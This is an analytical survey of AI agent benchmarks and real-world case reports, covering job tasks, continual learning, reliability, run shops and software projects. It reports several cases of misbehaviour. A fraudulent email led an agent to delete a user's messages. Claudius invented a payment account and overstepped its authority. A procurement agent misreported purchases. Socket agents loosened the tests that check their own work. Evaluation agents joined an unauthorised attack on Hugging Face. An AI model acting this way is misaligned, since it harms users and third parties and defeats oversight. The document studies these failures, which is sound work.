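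### What workers want to delegate

The developers who avoided METR's restriction showed which work they would rather not do without AI. In a survey called WorkBank, Shao and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,500 workers directly to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they would like AI to take over the duties of their own occupation.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, built 130 tasks from the duties that workers most wanted to give up. They chose 35 occupations with an average rating above 3 and a large total wage bill. Reporters, for instance, most wanted help checking facts against source material. The corresponding task requires an agent to compare several years of water-quality records with government guidance, identify the communities at risk and assemble the material for a story. GDPval's task for reporters starts later, with an editor's ready-made packet of sources.

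A model judge grades each JobBench result against an average of 35.6 criteria, grouped into chains. The agent gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it, so a correct conclusion reached through a wrong step gets no credit. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code had the best score on the harder half of the tasks, at 45.9%, and GPT-5.5 in Codex was second at 42.7%. Opus 4.7 scored 64.2% on arts and media work and 38.8% on management. ACTION's *JobBench rankings provided by Radha Poovendran* reports that Meta has since said Muse Spark 1.1 leads the ranking.

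Recent models score above 70% on GDPval, but those scores aren't directly comparable with the ones Li and colleagues report. Li and colleagues deliberately gave agents cluttered and sometimes conflicting files, and they marked more strictly than GDPval's experts. They also left out the duties that workers want to keep, so their results can't show whether agents do worse on the work people want to hand over. The reporters' example does show a narrower mismatch, in which agents are good at producing a polished article from selected sources but reporters would rather have help with the checking that comes first.

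Li and colleagues present JobBench as a test of agents that assist professionals instead of replacing them, but the agent works alone for up to an hour and can't ask the professional anything. The score also doesn't include the time the professional would need to check the result.

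## Studies of why agents fail

Success rates show how often an agent fails but not what a developer should fix. To find the causes, researchers read the records of failed runs and classify the mistakes, or they change one component of an agent and measure whether it fails less.

### Reading traces and changing components

Annotators classify failures by reading the trace of each run, the full record of its actions and results, and labeling what went wrong. Careful studies also report how often annotators agree. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) collected more than 60 named kinds of error from 27 benchmark, classification and audit papers and grouped them into six clusters. These include tool calls with wrong inputs, plans that meet one constraint but break another, and the coordination failures common in multi-agent systems.

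A trace shows what happened before a failure but not what caused it. If agents repeat a tool call needlessly in 60% of failed runs but also in 55% of successful ones, stopping the repetition would probably help very little. Even a large difference could arise because hard tasks produce both repetition and failure. Annotators who read only failed runs can't detect either problem.

Researchers can test a suspected cause of failure by running the same model on the same tasks with and without one component. The tasks are equally hard in both conditions, so a drop in failures must come from the change or from chance. But if the new component also uses more computing, the extra computing may explain the drop. And a successful remedy doesn't always show the original cause, since a checker may catch errors that began with poor planning.

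### Losing track of the task

In the invoice example, the agent has to remember that the manager approved four extra chairs, that she hasn't yet amended the order, and that the invoice hasn't been posted. This information is part of the task state, which consists of the requirements, the work done so far and the facts discovered. In many harnesses, the task state exists only as passages scattered through a growing history, among old plans and failed attempts.

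Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which web agents succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks. The success rate fell below 10% when the same tasks were part of a longer history, although the information still fitted in the context window. The agents failed mostly because they lost track of the objective or got stuck in loops.

*LongHorizon-Harness*, from a team at Alibaba, moves the task state into a separate record. A manager agent reads the record and defines one subtask and the criteria for completing it. An executor carries out the subtask without seeing the history of earlier rounds. An auditor, which may inspect the computer but not change anything, compares the result with the criteria. The manager marks an item as complete only if the auditor has confirmed it, then defines the next subtask.

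On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Qwen 3.7-Plus succeeded 69.7% of the time in Claude Code. Adding the manager, the record and the auditor, with the same model and executor, raised the success rate to 77.2% and removed about a quarter of the failures. Token use fell by 24%, so extra computing can't explain the gain. On WeaveBench, whose tasks mix screens and command lines, completed tasks rose from 59 to 92 out of 114, but token use more than doubled, and some of that gain may come from the additional attempts.

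The experiment gives good evidence that the whole arrangement helps. The team introduced the written record, the fresh context and the auditor together, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from each. Removing them one at a time would separate their effects.

Newer models have narrowed this gap, at least in software, since an agent could hardly finish a week-long programming task without keeping track of its work. But they still benefit from outside help. On 17 game tasks from WeaveBench, the harness raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.7, the stronger model, from 0.68 to 0.81 and that of Qwen from 0.52 to 0.73. Both gains are about two-fifths of the possible improvement.

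### Checking finished work

An agent that has misread a requirement will probably misread it again when checking its own work. It may also treat its earlier claims of success, which remain in its history, as facts. One WeaveBench task required the agent to standardise a document's headings using the word processor's own commands. When Qwen ran in Claude Code alone, it edited the underlying file instead, saw that the headings looked right, and stopped, scoring zero. With LongHorizon-Harness, it followed the required procedure and scored 0.89, and the auditor confirmed the style of all 15 headings.

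Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten leading agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved results. The researchers blamed this partly on a "verification gap", meaning that the agents often couldn't tell which attempt had solved the task.

The largest improvements come from checkers outside the model. On TravelPlanner, where an itinerary must satisfy many constraints, GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and adding formal verifiers and critics raised the best result to about 65%. Formal verifiers can only check requirements that can be stated precisely, such as a limit on total hotel prices, so they can't judge whether a report is persuasive.

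A model can audit that kind of work, but the auditor used between 19% and 38% of the tokens in LongHorizon-Harness. An auditor running the same model as the executor may also miss the same errors. Still, the SIMMER planning tests showed that stronger models are better at checking their own work.

### Where an agent can keep what it learns

If the office manager tells an agent that one supplier always rounds orders up to full pallets, the agent should use that information next month as well as today.

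The model can use every word of the manager's explanation while it is in the context window, but the next session normally starts without it. Stored notes can last for years, and the harness puts them back into the context when they seem relevant, but they contain only what the agent chose to record. Changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, could make the model apply the lesson by default, without taking up any context. This requires more training, which costs more than saving a note and can damage existing skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

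*Continual Learning Exam* expresses all of these as one update:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ).

Here θ is the model's weights, s is what the harness retains, e is the new experience, and U is the rule for learning from it. In the tests described below, θ stays fixed and only s changes.

### The argument over learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in June 2025 that language models are hard to employ mainly because they don't improve with experience as employees do. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated their work five out of ten. He still hired people for these tasks because his editors had learned his tastes and noticed many small things that worked with the audience.

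A user can rewrite an agent's instructions, but Patel thinks this is a poor substitute for practice. He compares it to teaching the saxophone by dismissing each pupil at the first mistake and giving the next pupil written advice. Without progress on this problem, he expected AI to replace fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs, even if developers collected more data on office tasks.

One reply is that long contexts and written skills are enough. Patel himself found that a model's suggestions improved during a session after he rewrote a bad paragraph. If the context window could hold months of such corrections, or the agent could distil them into good written procedures, the agent might learn most of what an employee does. Patel answers that summaries lose the reasons behind decisions. Claude Code sometimes undid an optimisation he had worked hard on, because the harness had dropped the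 explanation when it condensed the session. He expects bigger losses outside programming, where less of the relevant knowledge is written down.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that changing a model's weights could work much as human learning does. An agent could tell from a colleague's comments or its own checks whether something had gone well or badly, and train on that. Current models are worse than people at judging their own results and need more examples, but Greenblatt considered these differences of degree. He also thought other weaknesses, such as confusion during the work, held agents back more in most jobs.

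Patel also pointed out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that developers put a lot of effort into training models in particular office skills, such as making slides. He took this as a sign that they don't expect models to pick up these skills at work. That inference is weak, because even if every copy of a model could learn to make slides on the job, it would be cheaper to teach the skill once before release.

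### Tests of continual learning in 2026

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents learn over a series of tasks. It runs each system with and without experience from earlier tasks, because scores may also rise if the later tasks are easier. In one of its six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that stores some prices in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

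They measure the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (average with memory − average without) / (maximum − average without).

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without its past and 55 with it has a gain of 25%.

| Model | What the system retains | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notes | 18.2% | $32 |
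| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | A playbook maintained by ACE | 8.6% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notes | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues found that no purpose-built memory system clearly beat keeping the whole history, and most did worse. Agents often repeated early mistakes even when told their answers were wrong. The study compares each system only with itself, so the table can't show how much faster or slower a person would learn.

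Written skills did better in Guan, Wang and colleagues' *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), which has 100 related tasks in each of five fields. Agents received feedback after each task and could write or revise reusable instructions. They scored higher when they worked through the tasks in order than when they started afresh each time in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field. In a closer comparison of two models in three fields, agents averaged 0.47 with nothing carried over from earlier tasks, 0.57 with only the history and feedback, and 0.57 with a skill library as well. The library helped most on tasks that required a fixed procedure or a precise format.

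Some of this learning may be shallow. GPT-5.3-Codex's answers to the short healthcare questions exactly matched the expected answers 32% of the time when it started afresh and 86% of the time when it worked in sequence. An agent could make much of that gain by learning what form of answer the grader accepts.

Prior knowledge gives agents little advantage in games with invented rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 such text games, including one in which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents played each game five or ten times. When the harness discarded the records of previous games, Kimi K3 barely improved and Claude Opus 5 got slightly worse. When it kept the complete records, Kimi K3's score rose by 17 points out of 100 between the early and late games, and Claude Opus 5's rose by 11.

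Kimi K3 scored higher with raw records than with any form of summary, while Opus 5 did about as well with written lessons as with the records. Summaries can do harm when the agent draws the wrong lesson. In a gem-making game, after one combination of ingredients failed, an agent wrote a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. OpenAI offers a partial remedy for GPT-6 Astra, an experimental feature that the company says can search earlier messages and tool results for details missing from the model's notes.

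In a better harness, the newest agents learned these games about as well as the best people:

| Player | Best score | Average score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Best human player | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |

People tried more varied strategies and their best results were higher, but the top agents did better on average. The difference between GPT-5 Mini and the leading agents also suggests that better models have narrowed the gap with people in short-term learning.

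Failures in longer work are harder to interpret. In Continual Learning Exam, an agent moves through five connected assignments in one job and must pass each to unlock the next. With one chance to revise after feedback, Claude Opus 5 passed 47.7% of all assignments and finished 28 of the 120 sequences. The low completion rate can't be attributed to poor learning alone, because an agent could also fail through lack of skill, and one failure ends the sequence. Continual Learning Exam notes that isolating what agents carry from one sequence to the next would require a matched run with their memory erased between sequences.

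*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, followed agents through 12 hours of work on 134 tasks. The average score fits the curve

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β),

where Smax is the ceiling, tmid is the time at which the agent reaches half of it, and β determines how steeply the score rises. Claude Opus 4.8 had a fitted ceiling of 55% and reached half of it in 0.8 hours. The formula gives about 39% after two hours and 51% after twelve, so most of the improvement came early. The ceilings are extrapolations, though. GLM 5.1 has a higher one, at 63%, but the curve puts it at only about 38% after twelve hours.

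These results don't support the strongest reading of Patel's claim, since agents improve when the harness keeps their history. His comparison with an employee after six months remains largely untested. The evidence for the reply to Patel is strongest when the agent's whole history fits in the context window, which becomes difficult over months of work. None of these tests involves frequent changes to the model's weights.

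### Visual and spatial perception

An agent that works from screenshots must infer where objects are, how they fit together and what has moved. Patel points out that developers also have no collection of recorded computer use comparable to the text available for training.

An agent can fail a visual task for reasons other than the model's poor vision. Of the 12 WeaveBench tasks involving space or 3D objects, GPT-5.5 completed seven in Codex, four in OpenClaw and three in Claude Code. LongHorizon-Harness raised Qwen's total from two to eight, which suggests that poor organisation had caused many of Qwen's failures too.

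Twelve tasks are too few for precise estimates. The developers expect auditing to help less where the model's perception is the limit, because auditing can't help if the model can't see the fault. The agent can often avoid this problem when a program supplies an accessibility tree. Newer models do better on visual desktop work, but they still leave most OSWorld 2.0 workflows unfinished.

### Judgement where no test exists

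A coding agent gets an error message when its code fails, but an agent choosing a research question or drafting legal advice may get no sign that it has made a mistake. METR's judgement tasks show agents' weakness without such feedback most directly.

Scores from ContinualSkillBench also suggest that agents lack judgement. On the law tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 85% of the short questions correctly but earned only 27% of the credit for open-ended answers, which a model graded against a list of criteria. Some of the open-ended tasks came from harder sources, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to lack of judgement.

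Feedback on earlier cases is a promising remedy. When Opus 4.7 worked through the healthcare tasks in sequence with this feedback, its score on open-ended answers rose from 0.28 to 0.52. But the same kind of feedback lowered its score on open-ended mathematics from 0.40 to 0.21. Agents may also partly be learning the grader's preferences. METR's results suggest that the gap has narrowed over the past year but not closed.

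### Different results from the same task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability separately from average accuracy by running 15 models five times on each task. The tasks were 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench whose answer keys had passed an outside check. Two members of the team, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that reliability will lag behind capability.

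If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its outcome consistency is the average of

(2p − 1)²

over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it. Four successes in five give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent with an even chance on every run would average about 0.2 over five runs, so even that score can mean pure chance.

Consistency was low for all the models and hardly improved over 24 months of releases. One cause is that small numerical differences in how computers run the model can change an agent's early choice and therefore its later steps. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Consistency also varied with the kind of work and was higher on METR's software tasks.

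The researchers also had agents rate their confidence. When a well-calibrated agent reports 70% confidence, it succeeds about 70% of the time. But an agent that reports 70% on every task can be perfectly calibrated, and its user still can't tell which results to check. That requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence in runs that succeed than in runs that fail. Recent models were much better calibrated. Their discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

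Newer models broke fewer rules, though incorrect charges and refunds remained their most common violation. They generally handled tool failures that the researchers introduced, but many still gave different results when someone reworded the request without changing its meaning. Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score, which rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

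Some of these problems would disappear if agents became accurate enough, since an agent that always succeeds is also consistent. Until then, the distinction matters most for unsupervised work. A person reviewing an agent's code can tolerate unpredictable errors that would be unacceptable in a system that issues refunds by itself. The study used one harness per benchmark, and its newest models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the leading agents of late 2026 may be more consistent. LongHorizon-Harness may reduce the worst failures. With it, Qwen's scores on all six WeaveBench games where it had scored 0.04 or less rose to between 0.30 and 0.92, though scores picked for being low would tend to rise on a second attempt anyway.

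### Misleading text met during a task

An agent reads instructions and evidence as text in the same context, so it can mistake a sentence on a web page or in an email for an instruction from its user. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks of this kind on its browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without added safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one test, a fraudulent email led the agent to delete the user's messages without asking.

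That November, the company reported that about 1% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in a different and more demanding test, and it still described the remaining risk as meaningful. At that rate, if a thousand agents each faced one attack, about ten attacks would succeed. A compromised agent that can only read invoices might file a false report, while one that can release payments might send money to a thief.

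Newer models and safeguards have narrowed this gap, according to the developer's own figures. Ordinary reliability tests, such as the one by Rabanser and colleagues, provide little independent confirmation because they leave out deliberate attacks. Restricted permissions and human approval can limit the damage from attacks that still succeed.

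## Case reports of agents left to work

A case report describes what happened when someone gave an agent a real job and mostly left it alone. It can show that a task is possible, since one working compiler proves that agents can write a compiler. It can also show how the work goes over weeks or months and how much people helped, which a test score leaves out.

Case reports can't show how often agents succeed, because people rarely publish failed attempts. If 20 teams try a project at which agents succeed one time in ten, there is an 88% chance that at least one team will have a success to report. Journalists also favour spectacular failures, so they are more likely to write about a café whose agent orders 3,000 rubber gloves than one whose agent orders a single box.

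### Project Vend

In the spring of 2025, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment, and Anthropic built it with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and dealt with customers over Slack. It kept notes because the shop's history would not fit in its context window. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and also acted as its wholesaler, but Claudius was not told that they were the wholesaler.

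The shop lost money, with its steepest loss coming from metal cubes. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

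Correcting Claudius had little lasting effect. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Overnight on 31 March, it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this behaviour, which a test lasting an hour or two would probably have missed.

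Anthropic's *Project Vend* follow-up (December 2025) describes a second phase in which weeks with a loss became rare and the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, compare prices in a web browser, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering, though a person still had to make the purchases.

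Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedure. In the first phase, Claudius had answered requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. The new prompt required it to research both before answering, so it quoted higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones.

Adding a manager helped less. A second agent, Seymour Cash, became chief executive and could set sales targets and rule on requests to treat customers leniently. It approved about eight times as many of these requests as it refused. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Cash also made an arithmetic error in one progress report, which listed revenue of $2,649.20 as $12,287.25 short of a $15,000 target, understating the gap by $63.55. Both agents ran on the same model, so the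 manager had many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses. A third agent, which designed and ordered branded clothing, was more successful, perhaps because its work was clearly separate from Claudius's.

Nobody can tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the model, tools, prompts and number of agents over the same months, and its staff were also growing tired of haggling.

The agents also remained easy to mislead. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. Anthropic then lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters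 talked it into giving away its entire stock and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

By June 2026, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that people could do much better than the agent running the vending machine in Anthropic's office. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his view and a less successful trial at Fortune, where about 25 journalists asked another Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter of authorisation. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods barely arrived in time. Petersson may be right about a machine with steady, friendly customers.

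Andon Labs had simulated a vending machine business, in a test called Vending-Bench, before opening a real one. IntuitionLabs reports that leading models of 2025 earned thousands of dollars on average in the simulation, compared with $844 for a human baseline. Some runs collapsed as the history grew long, and the real shop had similar trouble with memory. The simulated profits were a poorer guide to the real shop's results, because a simulation contains only the difficulties its designers thought of, and Anthropic's staff spent months inventing new ones. The comparison is also loose, since the models differed and Project Vend's first agent had only simple tools.

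### A shop and a café

Andon Labs opened two larger businesses in April 2026. Both had to find their own customers, a part of commercial work that the Remote Labor Index leaves out.

Luna, an agent based on Claude models, runs Andon Market in San Francisco. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000, a credit card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. It chose the merchandise, advertised jobs and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off. It hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, from the shop's first two weeks, reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

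etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months, sales had reached about $20,000 and the AI alone had cost about as much. LobsterBlog, a newsletter, puts the remaining budget at $61,186.

The true loss is probably larger than the $38,814 missing from the budget. If the shop spent that sum and all its sales revenue, it spent about $59,000. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month would take $37,500, leaving about $21,300. Two full-time employees together work roughly 1,760 hours in five months, so even if Luna had bought no stock, the remainder would pay them only about $12 an hour. That is below California's minimum wage, so Andon Labs must be covering some costs from other funds, unless the landlord waived some months' rent.

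Many new shops lose money in their first five months, and Andon Labs has no similar shop with a human manager to compare this one with. Luna's individual decisions are therefore better evidence than the shop's balance. Luna priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48, although the book normally sells for $25. It also managed its staff very passively. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna dismissed them. Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it.

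Andon Labs' staff eventually told Luna to search its memory for policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. According to LobsterBlog, Luna first recommended a formal warning and proposed dismissal only after a person made clear that they wanted this. The staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. In July another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue". Petersson thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner. He welcomes Luna's kindness to employees but notes that more ruthless models made more money in tests.

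Luna still had the policy in its stored notes when staff told it to look there. Storing more notes would not have helped, because Luna did not check the ones it had.

Andon Café, in Stockholm, opened in mid-April under an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of just over $21,000. AJC's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that by May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, though much of the money had gone on setup. The setup went fairly well. Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) describes how Mona arranged electricity and internet access, obtained permits for outdoor seating, advertised for baristas and opened accounts with wholesalers.

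Mona managed orders badly. Besides the rubber gloves, it bought 6,000 napkins, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. A member of Andon Labs' staff suggested that earlier orders had dropped out of the agent's context window. If so, the harness was as much at fault as the model, since a program that showed current stock before each order would prevent most of these mistakes.

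Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November there were fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Even at $10 a purchase, sales would be less than $100 a day, compared with at least $200 in the first weeks, when curiosity probably helped.

*Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Kenh14, reports that Mona stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food in the summer because the café was throwing some away. Customers who came in at lunchtime found nothing to eat except wrapped chocolate balls, and left. Suppose a bun costs the café $1.50 and sells for $5. Ordering another bun is then worthwhile whenever the chance of selling it is above 30%, so a café that never throws a bun away is ordering too few. The accounts show the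 cost of wasted buns but not the sales lost when customers leave without buying. Andon Labs had by then moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model, but this had not solved the problem.

These businesses depend on people more than Petersson suggests in describing them as having no human decision-makers. According to Luna's responses to Sherwood News, a person approves certain spending, and major decisions, such as changes to opening hours, go to a board. Andon Labs also had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law, according to etailment. The Stockholm business needs less direct involvement from the company. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that an employee who lives nearby looks after the cash register and technical matters but rarely visits. Anyone copying either business would have to pay for this help too.

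### Large software projects

Agents left to write software have produced much better results. In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. The agents worked without an orchestrator or internet access. Their compiler came to about 100,000 lines and could build the Linux operating system.

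Carlini supplied the goal, the harness and the tests, and he changed the harness and tests when he saw the agents going wrong. At one point all 16 agents kept hitting the same fault when compiling Linux and overwriting one another's repairs. He had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the files in each attempt so each agent could look for faults in a different part. The computing cost about $20,000. The finished compiler still needed GCC to compile a small part of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC produces with optimisations turned off. By the end of the project, new features often broke existing ones.

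In a larger job, agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. The port involved 535,496 lines in 11 days, with about 50 workflows and one supervising engineer. To read all of the nearly 49,000 lines a day, the engineer would have had to read 81 lines a minute for ten hours, so the supervision must have relied mainly on automatic checks. A port suits such checks well because most questions about what the new program should do can be answered by checking the old one. Bun's existing tests could also run against either version, since most were written in JavaScript and TypeScript.

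The agents in both projects had a fixed goal. In *Instant Software Factories*, Jiang and Lysenko (2026) studied agents that maintain software continuously and find much of their own work. Their main case, which they observed for 15 days at the security company Socket, is a command-line program that applies security patches. About 30 agents started on a schedule, each doing one limited task such as looking for bugs, fixing one or reviewing a fix. They coordinated only by reading the reports and proposed changes that other agents had left on GitHub, the website where the code is kept.

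The number of changes merged into the program rose from 2.2 a day to about 35. On one sampled day, the agents cost about $1,200 for 69 merged changes, or $17 each, excluding automatic testing. These figures measure activity more than progress, because agents filed 95% of the 704 new problem reports. Rewarding agents for closing reports could lead them to file more.

At least 25 of the 450 problems marked as fixed (5.6%) had incorrect fixes. Some fixes broke another case, and others only partly solved the problem. Other agents found most of these errors within a day. Because releases came several days after the repairs, the team corrected 14 of the incorrect fixes before they reached users, but seven shipped uncorrected. Jiang and Lysenko calculate that at most 418 of the 450 fixes both reached users and were correct, since 25 fixes had not shipped and seven had shipped with errors.

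People approved nearly every change, but they may not have examined many of them closely. One reviewer approved 502 changes, about 33 a day, without requesting a revision. Agents wrote 40 of the 58 changes to the automatic tests meant to check their work, and seven of those 40 loosened a check. Jiang and Lysenko found no sign of deliberate cheating. They propose hidden tests that the agents cannot edit.

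| | C compiler | Bun port | Patching program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The C language and a target, building Linux | The existing program | Standing objectives, such as finding bugs |
| Tests | Existing compiler tests, Carlini's own checks and GCC | Bun's existing tests | Existing tests, which agents could change |
| Human review | One researcher watching progress and revising the tests and harness | One supervising engineer | A second person approved 534 of 541 merged changes |
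| Budget | About $20,000 in computing | 11 days of an engineer's time, plus computing | About $1,200 on the sampled day, plus testing |

These projects make week-long time horizons on software tasks more believable, but they depended on Bun, its tests and GCC, which people had spent years writing. A firm with an old program and few tests would have to write the tests first, and an agent that misunderstood the program could write tests that confirm its own mistakes.

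Socket's second set of agents, which maintained the software that checks security patches, had more difficulty. That software returned no verdict in 28% of repeated checks. The agents spent $869 on 21 accepted repairs, or about $41 each, and people amended seven of the repairs. When the researchers replayed 14 of the repairs, three of the faults came back. Jiang and Lysenko also wrote a 1,400-word prompt to set up such a team of agents in one session, but they have not yet tested it.

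### Research without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried agents on work with no such tests. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. An attempt at one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

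Two rejections reveal little about the usual success rate. Even if the original authors would accept half of all such results, they would reject both of two results a quarter of the time. They know the questions better than anyone, but they may also be hard on an approach that differs from their own. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions. The report is useful because it shows where the agents fell short. They could build and run the experiments, but the people who had posed the questions did not accept the conclusions the agents drew from them. Epoch AI's staff found a similar weakness when they gave agents their own work to do, and so did METR when it asked models to design evaluations.

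### Coordination that nobody wanted

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. The Tampere experiments had found unprompted information sharing among four agents, whereas this episode involved hundreds acting together over several days. It is also evidence that agents can pursue a goal well past the limits their developer intended, even when the goal is only to do well on a test. These agents may have coordinated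 more easily than agents working for different employers would, because they were all in the same evaluation and had similar aims. One episode is also not enough to tell how often other groups would behave this way.

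## Records of agents in use

Companies' records of everyday use include the ordinary tasks and failures that rarely appear in case reports, so they can show how often agents succeed at what people ask of them. However, people choose which tasks to give an agent, and the companies with the most detailed records also sell agents.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day. In an update on 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often the agents complete a task on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

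Success varied even more between kinds of work. In the table, the figures for technical questions and for building environments are those reported in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the rest come from OpenAI.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
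| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models (inference) | 25% |

Some of the spread may come from task length, since answering a question usually takes less time than writing a piece of infrastructure. The low rate for inference code is still surprising, because the training-signal argument implies that agents will do well where a program can check the result, and a program can check whether inference code works and how fast it runs. Perhaps agents struggle because the code has to fit into a large private system that no public training data describes.

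OpenAI explained its method in September but revised it for the November figures. An AI classifier judged from the records whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks in 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, this method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Leaving out uncertain cases probably also favours work that is easy to check, because research plans have no equivalent of the passing test that settles the outcome of a coding task.

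According to the September report, people had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. A researcher who corrects an agent once may still save most of a day, so agents are useful on more tasks than they complete alone.

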